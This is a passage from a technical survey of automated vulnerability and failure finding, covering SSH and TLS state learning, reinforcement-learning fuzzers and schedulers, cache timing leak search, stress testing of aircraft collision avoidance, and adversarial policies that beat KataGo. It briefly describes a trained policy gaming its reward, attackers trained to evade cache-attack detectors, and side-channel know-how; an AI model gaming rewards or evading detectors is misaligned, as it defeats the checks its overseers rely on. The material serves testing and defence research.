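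In *Finding SSH Strict Key Exchange Violations by State Learning*, Bäumer, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) tested ten servers that support the stricter mode. They learned 33 state machines, because each server can use several key exchange methods. Seven servers broke the rule, and two had severe vulnerabilities. One could leave a user logged in to an attacker's account. The other, Erlang's SSH server, accepted some messages during the handshake that should only come after login. Its learned machine showed a change of state where the connection should have closed, but the server gave no immediate reply, so the learner couldn't show how serious this was. The researchers investigated by hand and found that the server would run commands from a client that hadn't logged in, a flaw that received the maximum severity score of 10.

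The team used 94 message types, compared with at most 21 in earlier SSH studies. General equivalence tests are very slow with so many types, so the researchers designed a test for this rule. It takes the normal handshake and inserts up to two extra messages in every possible position. A four-message handshake has 5 positions for one extra message and 15 ways to place two, which gives 1 + 94 × 5 + 94² × 15 = 133,011 traces. The learner doesn't have to send most of them in full, because the server closes the connection early.

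They compared this test with general ones on OpenSSH, using 86 message types:

| Equivalence test | Time | Queries | States found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal handshake with insertions, plus some random traces | 3.4 minutes | 8,906 | 9 |
| Random traces | 53 minutes | 45,466 | 8 |
| Randomised Wp-method (a refinement of the W-method) | 10.4 hours | 792,680 | 38 |
| Wp-method | Stopped after 35.8 hours | 4,533,240 | 18 |

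All four found the same six handshake states. The fast test is a good choice for this rule but a poor one for exploring the whole server, because it found far fewer of the states after the handshake.

### The alphabet and the translator

The alphabet is the list of message types a learner can send, and it limits what the learner can find. Choosing it takes expert knowledge of the protocol. Maehren and colleagues included messages that only a server should send, because the libssh flaw that let clients skip the login involved such a message. De Ruiter and Poll say their findings differ from those of Beurdouche and colleagues partly because the two teams' tools supported different features.

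Adding a message type to the test alphabet can make the inferred state machine infinite. OpenSSL saved up keep-alive requests during the handshake and answered them afterwards, so each additional request created a new state. De Ruiter and Poll had to remove that message from the alphabet.

The learner also needs a translator, usually called a mapper or test harness, to turn a name such as PASS into a real message and turn the reply back into a name. For an encrypted protocol, the translator must calculate keys and checksums even when messages arrive in a nonsensical order. Bäumer and colleagues wrote their own SSH implementation for this purpose. The translator also relies on assumptions about how the server reacts to each message. If the translator switches to new keys and the server doesn't, the server rejects everything that follows, and the learned machine may contain misleading extra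 states.

Building the translator is the main effort, according to de Ruiter and Poll, but one translator works for every implementation of a protocol.

### Flaws that learning finds and misses

Learning a state machine is well suited to finding skipped logins and messages that a server accepts in the wrong order, because these appear in the learned machine even if the server keeps running normally. Fuzzers that rely on crashes usually miss them. Some newer fuzzers narrow this gap. *Extending Puffin and Dolev-Yao Based Fuzzing to MbedTLS* (Lenaerts, 2026) applies one that looks for errors in protocol logic as well as memory errors.

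Fuzzers that change individual bytes are better than learners at finding flaws in how a server handles message contents. A learner usually sends one or a few fixed versions of each message, so it won't discover that a server fails on an unusual length field or a malformed certificate. De Ruiter and Poll state that their method would not have detected Heartbleed, a memory flaw in OpenSSL. The method would also miss a backdoor that opens only after a client has sent the same message 100 times, because the equivalence tests use much shorter message sequences.

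### When replies depend on time

L* assumes that the same trace always produces the same replies. A late reply can break this assumption, because the learner may record silence for one message and attribute the reply to the next. This happened with miTLS, one of the nine TLS implementations, until de Ruiter and Poll made the learner wait 1.5 seconds for replies. Learning miTLS then took 53 minutes, while another implementation that needed the same number of queries but only a half-second wait took 18 minutes.

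A server's own timers cause similar trouble. OpenSSH disconnects clients that take too long to log in, so a trace that succeeds when the learner runs quickly can fail when it runs slowly. If a reply contradicts an earlier one, Bäumer and colleagues repeat the trace and use the most common of 13 answers.

Maehren and colleagues took a majority of seven and lengthened the waiting time when contradictions became frequent. They needed both measures because they learned from live websites, where network delays vary and one address may lead to several servers. Learning finished on 1,285 (22%) of the 5,851 domains that supported TLS. Most of the others exceeded the time limits of one to three days. They still found 11 domains that left one of the client's messages out of the check against tampering, and two whose error responses could help an attacker decrypt data.

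Majority votes make learning possible but can hide timing-dependent vulnerabilities. If a race condition lets a client skip the login in one run out of 50, the vote will almost certainly discard the reply from that run as noise. A tester looking for races should keep the minority replies and investigate them separately.

Some learners include time in the machine itself, for example by using clocks and conditions such as "accept PASS only within 30 seconds of USER". The learner must then work out the conditions and which messages reset which clocks. In a leading algorithm of this kind, a single query about a sequence of events can require exponentially many real tests (Bruyère, Garhewal and colleagues, 2024, *Active Learning of Mealy Machines with Timers*).

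Their own algorithm uses timers that count down and cause a visible event when they reach zero, which makes it easier to find what started a timer. Suppose a server disconnects a client 30 seconds after some earlier message. The learner repeats the trace but sends the USER message one second later, keeping the other messages at their original times. If the disconnection also comes one second later, USER started the timer. If it comes at the same time as before, another message did. The method is efficient only if the learner can avoid cases where several events happen at the same moment and their order is unclear.

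A prototype learned realistic benchmarks efficiently, but Bruyère and colleagues say no scalable algorithm yet exists for timed machines in general. Timed learners could find a login window that stays open too long, but they don't control the order of threads inside a server, so they can't replace a controlled scheduler.

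## Reinforcement learning as a way to choose tests

In reinforcement learning, a program, here called the learner, tries actions, gets a numerical reward after each one, and gradually shifts toward actions that lead to a high total reward. In testing, the actions are parts of a test, and the reward represents something the tester wants, such as new coverage or a crash. Unlike automata learning, reinforcement learning doesn't need a map of the system.

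### Testing as a decision process

Reinforcement learning problems are usually described mathematically as Markov decision processes. At each step, the learner observes a state and chooses an action, and the system under test produces a reward and a new state. "Markov" means that the reward and the new state depend only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. An episode is one test, from one reset of the system to the next.

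| System under test | State | Action | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| File reader | Part of the input file | Next mutation | Amount of code run |
| Server | Messages and replies so far | Next message | New coverage or a sanitizer report |
| Multithreaded program | Part of the program's current data | Which thread runs next | Penalty for returning to a familiar state |

Adaptive stress testing of driving and flying systems uses the same formulation, as do adversarial policies in games.

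The state has to contain enough information. If the toy server answers every successful command with "OK" and the state is only the latest reply, the learner can't distinguish the trace REQUEST from the trace REQUEST, RELEASE, so it can't learn that USE is harmful only after the second. Adding recent messages to the state solves this problem but creates many more states to learn about.

Q-learning is a standard method for learning a policy. It keeps a number Q(s, a) for each state s and action a, which estimates the total future reward from taking that action and choosing well afterwards. After each step, it updates the number:

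```
new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × (reward + γ × highest Q in the next state)
```

The learning rate α sets how far one result moves the estimate. The discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less than immediate ones.

Suppose a tester applies Q-learning to the toy server with α = 0.3 and γ = 0.7. The state is the list of messages sent so far, and the reward is 1 for a sanitizer report and 0 otherwise. All Q values start at 0. In one episode, the learner happens to send REQUEST, RELEASE, USE, and the sanitizer reports the use after free. The learner then updates its values, starting from the last message:

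| Messages sent so far | Next message | Calculation | New Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| REQUEST, RELEASE | USE | 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × (1 + 0.7 × 0) | 0.3 |
| REQUEST | RELEASE | 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × (0 + 0.7 × 0.3) | 0.063 |
| (nothing) | REQUEST | 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × (0 + 0.7 × 0.063) | 0.013 |

Sending RELEASE earned no reward, but it now has a positive value because it led to a state where a reward was available. So in principle, Q-learning suits multi-step vulnerabilities, whose early steps look useless until the last one is taken.

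### Rewards that come too late

In this example, the learner found the bug by luck, because every Q value is 0 until the first sanitizer report and the learner chooses at random until then. For the earlier flaw that needs five messages in order, the first report would still take 3.2 million tries on average, and by then the tester already has the bug. Rewarding only failures therefore mainly helps find shorter routes to a known failure, or other failures nearby.

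Most researchers add rewards for earlier signs of progress. The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) recommends using the results of running the program as the main reward in fuzzing, and adding coverage when exploration matters. Increases in coverage can also be too rare, so *HiFuzz* (2026), which tests processors, adds a reward for code that looks different from earlier tests. Another approach, Go-Explore, returns to promising earlier states before exploring further.

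Developers can also supply waypoints, which are intermediate conditions that a test should reach. *Reward Augmentation in Reinforcement Learning for Testing Distributed Systems* (2024) used waypoints to steer tests towards 26 chosen groups of states in three benchmark systems, and found new bugs. But someone who understands the protocol has to choose the waypoints, so this method replaces some of the search with expert work.

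Any substitute reward also creates a risk that the learner may maximise it without finding flaws. *SoK: The Pitfalls of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cybersecurity* (McFadden, Foley and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a network defence policy that locks every account. The policy might score well if the reward counts only prevented attacks, but it would be useless.

### Bandits choose without planning

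Many fuzzers that use reinforcement learning solve a simpler problem called a multi-armed bandit, named after a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. The learner repeatedly picks one of several options and tracks how much reward each has produced, without considering how a choice affects later states.

The usual method for choosing mutations is UCB1, according to *Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing* (2026). UCB1 picks the option with the highest score:

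```
score = average reward + √(2 × ln(total choices) / times this option was chosen)
```

Suppose a fuzzer has flipped bits 90 times, finding new coverage nine times, and has swapped messages ten times, finding none. Flipping bits scores 0.10 + 0.32 = 0.42, and swapping messages scores 0 + 0.96 = 0.96. UCB1 therefore tries another swap, because ten failures are weak evidence that swapping doesn't work.

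A bandit can learn that swapping messages often earns a high reward, but not that sending RELEASE now is useful because it makes a later USE harmful. A contextual bandit can at least adapt its choice to the current input. *CLUTCH CONTROL* (Foley, Maffeis and colleagues, 2025) trained one to choose where to mutate JavaScript programs. Compared with choosing locations at random in three existing fuzzers, it produced 20.3% more valid tests and 8.9% more coverage per test on average. These gains are measured per test, so they exclude any extra time the bandit takes to choose.

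Bandits are popular partly because they need little computation. *CAROL* (2026), which divides processor time among several fuzzers, takes microseconds to make each decision, and the fuzzing turn that follows lasts seconds. It learns during the test, without earlier training on the target.

Most of the research is about fuzzing. *Reinforcement Learning for Software Vulnerability Analysis* (Caro Vásquez, Figueroa Flores and Marquez Ortega, 2026) reviews 21 studies, of which 15 deal with guided fuzzing and three with detecting vulnerabilities directly. Eight of the studies use deep Q-networks, which estimate Q values with a neural network instead of storing them in a table, and about six use bandits.

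The reviewers also judged whether each type of problem needs reinforcement learning. They consider it a good fit for exploring program paths, where each choice affects the next, but think bandits are enough for choosing which seed input to mutate. One study labels a piece of code as vulnerable or safe in a single step, which the reviewers regard as little different from ordinary classification.

The review focuses on C and C++, and its search terms don't mention concurrency. None of its 21 studies controls thread order, so its counts show how research on fuzzing and code analysis is distributed, but not how much work exists on timing-dependent vulnerabilities.

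### Learning how to mutate a file

*Deep Reinforcement Fuzzing* (Böttinger, Godefroid and Singh, 2018) introduced the first fuzzer to use reinforcement learning. The fuzzer tested a program that extracts text from PDF files, starting from one 168-kilobyte file. The state was a piece of the file, 32 bytes long in the main tests. The actions included flipping bits, inserting words from a dictionary, and copying, shuffling or deleting the piece. A neural network estimated the Q value of each action. The learner usually took the action with the highest value, but sometimes picked another at random to explore.

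After 1,000 mutations, the team compared the learner's most recent 500 rewards with those from choosing among the same actions at random. The learner received 7.75% more reward when the reward was code coverage, 7% more when it was running time, and 11.3% more when it was a combination of the two. The team also trained the network on the first half of the file and tested it on the second half without further learning. The gain fell to 4.7%, which still suggests that the network had learned something about the file format.

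The evaluation doesn't report whether the fuzzer found any bugs. It also compares the learner only with random choices, not with an established fuzzer such as AFL. The coverage reward counted all the code an input ran, so the learner could keep earning rewards by running the same code again. When Böttinger and colleagues rewarded only code that no earlier input had run, they saw no improvement.

The method didn't plan sequences either. The fuzzer restored the original file after every mutation and picked the next piece at random, so one action had no effect on the next state. In this form, it worked much like a contextual bandit, even though it used the Q-learning update.

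### Learning which thread to run

A controlled scheduler makes a series of dependent choices, and *Learning-based Controlled Concurrency Testing* (Mukherjee, Deligiannis and colleagues, 2019) used Q-learning to make them. The state is a hash, a short number calculated from part of the program's current data, such as the messages waiting for each thread. The action is which thread to run next.

Mukherjee and colleagues avoid the problem of rare rewards by giving the learner a reward of −1 at every step. With the same α and γ as in the toy server example, if threads A and B can both run and the scheduler picks A for the first time, A's Q value falls from 0 to −0.3. The scheduler gives each action a probability proportional to e^Q, so the next time it reaches this state, it picks A with probability 43% and B with probability 57%. Choices it has already made become less likely but remain possible.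 In practice, the penalty also grows with the number of visits to a state.

In a small demonstration, thread A sends 0s and thread B sends 1s to a third thread, which fails only if it receives one particular string of ten digits. Q-learning triggered the failure in about 10% of runs, whatever the string, while a random walk triggered it in less than 0.1%. PCT triggered it in 0.97% of runs when the string was nine zeros followed by a one, but never when the string alternated between 0 and 1, which requires many switches between threads.

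The demonstration favors Q-learning, because the scheduler could observe how many messages had matched so far. This gave it the same kind of partial credit as the annotation for the maze program. The scheduler performs like a random walk when it can't observe the state at all.

The main experiment used 15 programs, including production services from Microsoft, each with one known bug. Each scheduler had 100 sessions per program, with up to 10,000 runs per session. For six of the programs, the table shows the number of sessions in which each scheduler found the bug. "Greedy" always moves to the least-visited next state, so it uses information about the state but doesn't plan ahead.

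| Program | Q-learning | Greedy | Random walk | PCT, best of three settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raft, version 2 (agreement between servers) | 95 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Chord (distributed storage) | 34 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Production service 1 | 79 | 24 | 14 | 37 |
| Production service 2, version 2 | 97 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Paxos (agreement between servers) | 66 | 20 | 8 | 92 |
| SafeStack (shared data structure) | 1 | 23 | 0 | 0 |

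Q-learning was the only scheduler that found every bug at least once. Its largest gains come from learning to make choices within the programs, such as whether a timer fires, rather than from choosing threads. PCT makes these choices at random. When Mukherjee and colleagues made the Q-learning scheduler do the same, its result fell from 95 sessions to 1 on Raft and from 34 to 0 on Chord. Learning these choices is useful for testing because a real bug may need a particular timeout as well as a particular thread order.

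The choice of state again made a large difference. On SafeStack, adding the contents of the shared stack to the state raised the result from 1 session to 31. On Chord, adding the stored keys lowered it from 34 to 2, probably because the learner then had too many states to learn about. A tester can't easily tell in advance whether adding information to the state will help or hurt.

The Q-learning scheduler doesn't need a separate training phase, but each run takes longer. Overall, it was about seven times slower than a random walk and three times slower than PCT. The experiment limited the number of runs rather than the time, which somewhat favours Q-learning. The scheduler also has to learn from scratch on each new program.

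### Finding leaks through cache timing

Reinforcement learning suits timing leaks for a different reason, which is that they are difficult to find. A cache is a small, fast memory that holds copies of recently used data. If two programs share a cache, one program's accesses can push out the other's data, which then takes longer to read. By timing its own accesses, a program may detect which address the other program used, and if that address depends on a secret key, the delay reveals part of the key. These leaks are difficult to find because a single access may reveal nothing, and manufacturers often don't publish how their caches choose which data to remove.

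*AutoCAT* (Luo, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) turns the search into a guessing game. The test environment picks a secret address at the start of each episode. The learner can access its own addresses and see whether each access was fast or slow, let the other program use the secret address, or guess the secret. In some set-ups it can also remove data from the cache. A correct guess scores 1 and a wrong guess −1, and each step before the guess subtracts 0.01, which encourages short sequences.

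The guess also serves as the oracle. If the learner is right more often than chance, the cache is leaking. The reward comes only at the end of an episode, but with two possible secrets, even random guesses are right half the time, so the learner can start improving immediately instead of waiting for a first crash.

AutoCAT found leaks in all 17 simulated set-ups that the team lists. It also found them on three Intel processors within several hours, and its guesses were at least 99.3% accurate. Working out by hand how a cache replaces its data can take up to 100 hours, and a person must then design the sequence of accesses. One of AutoCAT's sequences led the team to a new method that leaked data up to 71% faster than earlier methods of its kind.

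Luo and colleagues estimate that brute force would need about 369 million steps to find a leak in one type of cache, compared with about 1 million for AutoCAT. For brute force, they counted only sequences of one textbook form as successes, but AutoCAT could also succeed with others, so the comparison probably exaggerates AutoCAT's advantage. It also doesn't show how AutoCAT compares with a fuzzer that uses feedback.

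AutoCAT is useful for checking defences. An earlier formal analysis, based on a simplified model, had concluded that the PL cache design was secure if the attacker and victim programs share no addresses. AutoCAT found a leak in about an hour. The design protects the victim's data from removal, but the victim's accesses still change the cache's record of which data was used most recently. AutoCAT found this leak without being given the answer, although other researchers had already reported it.

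In *MACTA* (2023), Cui, Yang and colleagues trained detectors alongside the attackers. The detectors recognised 97.8% of cases of an attack absent from training. But the trained attackers evaded a previously unseen detector up to 99% of the time.

AutoCAT can't show that a cache is safe, because failing to find an attack doesn't prove that none exists. The experiments used small caches or small parts of real ones, and experts had to classify the results by hand. The learner also controls when the other program runs, which a real attacker may be unable to do. *Efficient RL-based Cache Vulnerability Exploration by Penalizing Useless Agent Actions* (2025) tries to shorten training by adding a penalty for steps that can't help.

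### Common weaknesses in the research

McFadden and colleagues examined 66 papers from 2018 to 2025 that apply deep reinforcement learning, the kind that uses neural networks, to cybersecurity. Two reviewers checked each paper for 11 pitfalls. Every paper had at least two of them, and the average was 5.8.

| Pitfall | Papers clearly affected | Papers partly affected | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
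| No evidence that training had settled | 28 | 19 | Plot rewards throughout training |
| Missing training settings | 21 | 24 | Publish all settings |
| No check for variation between training runs | 38 | 6 | Train at least 5 policies, preferably 20 or more |
| Hidden information ignored | 20 | 20 | Include recent history in the state |
| Incomplete description of the decision process | 4 | 35 | Define states, actions, transitions and rewards |
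| Changes in the real system ignored | 23 | 13 | Vary conditions during training |
| Unclear source of the gains | 15 | 18 | Compare with random actions in the same set-up |
| No good case for using reinforcement learning | 8 | 21 | Compare with established methods |
| Test environment too simple | 12 | 15 | Use real systems or recognised benchmarks |
| Decision process doesn't match the real task | 17 | 6 | Check that actions affect later states and rewards match the goal |
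| Unrealistic assumptions about deployment | 10 | 9 | Limit information, queries and computing time |

Only ten of the 66 papers concern fuzzing or web security, and the reviewers don't publish results for individual papers, so it is unclear whether research on finding vulnerabilities does better or worse than average. The review also excludes methods that store Q values in a table, such as the scheduler by Mukherjee and colleagues.

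Comparing a trained policy with random actions is especially important because a good set of actions can produce much of the gain without any learning. In an experiment on altering malware reports to mislead a detector, McFadden and colleagues found that random choices performed well. Researchers who compare a trained policy only with older tools might credit learning with gains that came from the actions its designers supplied.

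Their experiments also show why repeated training matters. In a tool that looks for a common type of website flaw, they separated several state features that the original design had merged. With this change, the share of known flaws the tool found rose from 75.2% to 85.3% across 20 runs. But the 95% confidence intervals, 59.4–90.9% and 76.7–94.0%, overlap widely, so even 20 runs leave some doubt about the size of the gain.

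Policies can also transfer poorly to harder targets. McFadden and colleagues trained one policy to find database flaws only in websites that don't filter their input, and another on a mixture of filtered and unfiltered sites. Both policies found about 89% of the flaws in new unfiltered sites. On filtered sites, the first policy found 29.8% and the second 41.1%. Testing only on unfiltered sites would not have revealed the drop or the benefit of more varied training.

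Testers can sometimes avoid transferring a policy. *ReFuzz* (2025) reuses existing tests when fuzzing a processor, and a contextual bandit learns during the new search which of those tests add the most coverage.

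## Finding failures in trained driving, flying and game-playing systems

A trained policy runs much the same code at every step, whether it is driving well or about to crash. Only the numbers passing through its neural network change, so code coverage gives a tester almost no feedback. A failure may also build up over hundreds of steps, and the trace leading to a collision includes everything the other cars, the wind and the sensors did along the way.

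A simulator can report a collision, a fall or a lost game directly. It can also report how close a test came to failing, such as the smallest distance between two cars. This gives the search a measure of progress, which it lacked for the five-message flaw.

### The most likely path to a failure

*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) describes a method that searches for the most likely failures. A learner controls the disturbances in a simulator, which are random outside influences on the tested system, such as wind or other drivers. A probability model, which experts can write or fit to data, gives the probability p(x | s) of each disturbance x in each state s. The learner searches for the most probable series of disturbances that ends in a failure.

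The probability of a series is the product of the probabilities of its steps. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which is easier to use as a reward:

```
maximise     log p(x0 | s0) + log p(x1 | s1) + ... + log p(xT−1 | sT−1)
subject to   the final state sT is a failure
```

Suppose two series of three disturbances both end in a crash. In one, the car ahead brakes slightly harder than usual at each step, with probability 0.1 each time. In the other, it drives normally for two steps, with probability 0.9 each, and then swerves violently, with probability 0.00001. The natural logarithms of the probabilities sum to −6.9 for the first series and −11.7 for the second, so the gradual braking, which is more than 100 times as likely, scores higher. Without the probabilities, the learner could keep returning crashes caused by very unlikely swerves.

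The learner receives its reward in parts:

- At each step before the end, it receives log p(x | s), which is lower for less likely disturbances.
- If the run ends in a failure, it receives a fixed bonus.
- If the run ends without a failure, it loses an amount equal to the miss distance, a measure of how close the run came to failing.

If the bonus is large enough, the learner first tries to reach any failure and then looks for a more likely one.

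Lee and colleagues use Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible choices and spends more runs on branches that have led to high rewards. Like UCB1, it adds a bonus for rarely tried choices. The search doesn't need access to the simulator's internal state. At each step it picks a random seed, which the simulator uses to generate the disturbance, so the list of seeds is enough to replay a failure.

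### Near-collisions between aircraft

The team tested prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of a possible collision and instructs them to climb, descend or hold their vertical speed. The learner controlled how the simulated pilots flew when they weren't following an instruction. These pilots obeyed the first instruction after five seconds and later ones after three. A failure was a near-collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other.

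The learner found near-collisions from 18 of 100 starting situations with two aircraft, using 2,000 simulated runs for each. With three aircraft, it found them from 25 of 100. In a separate test with equal computing time, random simulation found no near-collisions.

These percentages are not failure rates, because the aircraft started on conflicting paths and the learner then steered the pilots towards trouble. In 75 million simulated encounters, a later version of ACAS X had a near-collision probability of about 0.036%, compared with 0.044% for TCAS, the system it was designed to replace.

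One failure depended on a window of a few seconds. The system issued an instruction to climb, but the two aircraft crossed in altitude before the pilot responded. The pilot then started climbing from below the other aircraft, and the system reversed its instruction too late.

Another failure came from the way ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs. An aircraft that receives conflicting messages from two others normally stays level while they climb or descend around it. Here, all three aircraft received conflicting messages, so they all got the same instruction and gained no vertical separation. The ACAS X developers already knew of the problem, which suggests that the learner was finding real weaknesses in the design.

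### Fuzzing the starting situation

Adaptive stress testing intervenes at every step, whereas a mutation fuzzer for policies usually changes only the starting situation, such as the weather and the positions of other cars, and then lets the simulation run. *MDPFuzz* (Pang, Yuan and Wang, 2021) replaces code coverage with a measure of how unfamiliar the resulting series of states is. It fits a Gaussian mixture model to earlier results, which describes them as a set of overlapping bell-shaped clusters. A series that is unlikely under this model counts as new behaviour.

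*Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)* (2025) compared MDPFuzz with a version that had no mixture model to guide it, and the simpler version found more faults in most cases.

Kang, You and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, therefore used the simpler version of MDPFuzz when they compared five fuzzers with random testing in July 2026. They tested one policy on each of three tasks:

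- In MountainCar, a car with a weak engine must rock back and forth to get out of a valley within 200 steps. The policy failed from 1.1% of random starting situations.
- In BipedalWalker, a two-legged robot must cross rough ground without falling for 300 steps. The policy failed from 1.6%.
- In CARLA, a realistic driving simulator, a car must reach its destination within 200 steps without a collision. The policy failed from 7.2%.

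Each method had five runs of 12 hours per task. The table shows the average number of distinct crashes per run, with crashes as a percentage of all tests in brackets. "Crash" here includes any failure to complete the task.

| Method | How it chooses tests | MountainCar | BipedalWalker | CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | No guidance | 5,731 (0.91%) | 8,026 (1.81%) | 157 (6.61%) |
| MDPFuzz, simplified | Fast mutation with light guidance | 5,861 (1.31%) | 11,945 (3.32%) | 291 (15.19%) |
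| CureFuzz | Favours results that a neural network predicts badly | 1,045 (1.21%) | 1,000 (1.14%) | 140 (6.33%) |
| G-Model | Generates unusual situations with a diffusion model | 1,210 (0.49%) | 1,050 (1.04%) | 188 (7.92%) |
| SeqDivFuzz | Stops tests that resemble earlier ones | 1,048 (1.21%) | 97 (1.32%) | 77 (3.81%) |
| QDFuzz | Searches for failures with different behaviour | 5,455 (1.20%) | 7,330 (5.56%) | 195 (9.02%) |

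MDPFuzz found the most crashes on every task, but it beat random testing by only 2% on MountainCar. Its lead on CARLA was much larger but less certain, because there were only five runs and the standard deviation of its crash count was 55% of the mean.

Random testing came second on MountainCar and BipedalWalker, mainly because it spends no time choosing what to test. It ran about 445,000 tests on BipedalWalker, compared with about 7,400 for SeqDivFuzz. On CARLA, every method ran only about 1,900 to 2,400 tests, so random testing had little speed advantage and came fourth. CureFuzz and SeqDivFuzz also discard starting situations so strictly that, on the two simpler tasks, they ran out before the 12 hours ended.

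Kang and colleagues counted two crashes as distinct if either the starting situation or the path differed, so thousands of crashes could share one cause. They then grouped the crashes by the policy's behaviour. On CARLA, MDPFuzz's crashes formed only 2 groups, compared with an average of 10.4 for G-Model and 6.2 for random testing. On BipedalWalker, QDFuzz's crashes formed the most groups, 16.4 on average, but random testing was close behind with 15.8.

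The ranking changes again when the crashes are grouped by starting situation. CureFuzz found the most varied crashes on CARLA, and SeqDivFuzz did on the other two tasks. Different methods rarely found crashes from the same seed inputs, so a tester can gain more from combining a fast method with one designed to find varied crashes than from running either one longer.

Variety also matters for repairs. Kang and colleagues retrained the BipedalWalker policy on crashes from each method and retested it. All six methods found fewer crashes in the policy retrained on SeqDivFuzz's crashes than in the original policy. But when the policy was retrained on CureFuzz's crashes, random testing found 48% more crashes than before. A developer who retrains a policy on known failures therefore also needs to test it with methods other than the one that found them.

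### Unrealistic and unavoidable failures

The main objection to all these results is that a simulated failure may be impossible in practice, or unavoidable. For example, a fuzzer could place a car where no driver could reach the destination in time, and then report the late arrival as a crash.

To exclude impossible tasks, Kang and colleagues gave each failed test to a second, independently trained policy and counted the failure only if that policy completed the task. The second policies failed from 0%, 0% and 2.5% of random starting situations on the three tasks. The check also discards any avoidable failure that both policies share.

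Lee and colleagues compared ACAS X with TCAS in a similar way, running both systems in parallel and rewarding the learner when only one had a near-collision. Across 2,700 starting situations, the learner found near-collisions that occurred only with ACAS X in 10 and only with TCAS in 22. In some of the ACAS X failures, TCAS had avoided the near-collision by warning the pilots earlier. ACAS X warns later to reduce unnecessary alerts, so the comparison exposed a drawback of that design choice. But it could easily have missed the three-aircraft coordination problem, which affected both systems.

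The probability model addresses the other half of the objection, whether a failure is realistic, but its estimates are only as reliable as its assumptions. Several of the near-collisions required a pilot to accelerate suddenly towards another aircraft. Lee and colleagues judged these even rarer than their model predicted, because real pilots receive an earlier traffic alert that the simulator left out. The model also gives probability densities, which are useful for ranking failures but not for estimating how many to expect per year. Experts still have to decide which failures justify a change, since a system that guarded against every sudden manoeuvre would alert pilots far too often.

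Real-world tests can check the simulator's assumptions. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) describes scripted test flights during the development of ACAS Xa, the version meant to replace TCAS directly, and a later nine-month evaluation in which the system flew across the United States. However, test pilots must keep a safe distance, so they can fly only a few encounters and can't reproduce near-collisions.

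### An opponent trained to beat one Go program

This objection is much weaker in a board game, where the rules define exactly what can happen. Any legal series of moves that beats a program in testing can also beat it in a real game.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) used this setting to test KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. They trained an adversarial policy, which is an opponent trained only to make one particular system fail. The adversary learned by playing against a fixed copy of KataGo, whereas KataGo had learned by playing against itself. When the adversary searched ahead, it used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. Because the adversary started with random moves and would almost never have beaten the final version of KataGo, it played weak early versions first.

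The first adversary got KataGo to end games too early, so the team added a rule that prevented this and trained a second adversary, which got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo misjudged whether its ring was safe, and typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. Sample games on the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, lasted 345 to 385 moves.

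The adversary won every game when KataGo played without search. The number of visits per move measures how far KataGo searches. At 4,096 visits, where KataGo plays much better than the best humans, the adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games. At 10 million visits, which can take more than an hour per move, it still won 72% of 50 games.

The adversary loses to amateur Go players, so these wins come from a specific weakness in the system it beats, not from greater skill. Ordinary players had not exposed the weakness in years of public use because nobody trying to play well would choose such moves.

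People can use the same strategy without a computer. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and then won 14 of 15 against a highly ranked KataGo program on a public server, according to the project's page *Human games*. He even won after giving the program a nine-stone head start. By contrast, The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top player, beat KataGo 2–1 in July 2026 with a two-stone head start and wasn't confident he could do it consistently.

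Other players reproduced the attack against four more Go programs. The trained adversary did much worse against programs it hadn't trained on, winning 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. The weakness is therefore widespread, but people can adapt the strategy to a new program better than the adversary can.

Training the second adversary to find the weakness took about 2,200 GPU-days, or 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes an approach called MADRID that uses less computation. It searches directly for situations that a policy handles badly instead of training an opponent.

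### Defences against the Go attack

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began playing a small share of its training games from positions taken from the attack. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against the new network, even with KataGo searching very little. But after further training, the adversary won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence on later networks, along with two others. One alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo against it, for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's network with a vision transformer, which processes the whole board at once instead of building up from small areas. For each defence, the team trained new adversaries:

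| Defence | Adversary's win rate | Visits per move by the defending program |
|---|---|---|
| Attack positions in training, December 2023 network | 65% | 4,096 |
| Attack positions in training, May 2024 network | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% | 65,536 |
| Vision transformer | 78% | 65,536 |

All three defences left the program open to a new version of the ring attack, but these win rates can't be used to rank them because the adversaries had different amounts of training. More search sometimes lowered an adversary's win rate. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the project, reports that the adversary's win rate against the December 2023 network fell from 65% to 27% when KataGo searched 65,536 visits. Another adversary won 81% of games against the nine-round defence at 512 visits but 4% at 4,096.

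Tseng and colleagues also found a different flaw in the December 2023 network, which needlessly gave away two stones and then couldn't legally recapture. An adversary that exploited this won 91% of games at 512 visits.

Training a program against a fixed attack takes less computation than finding a new one. In the nine-round experiment, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computation as training the defences. Each round protects the program against the variants it has trained on, but small changes to the shape of the ring can still defeat it. A human player finds these variants equally easy to handle.

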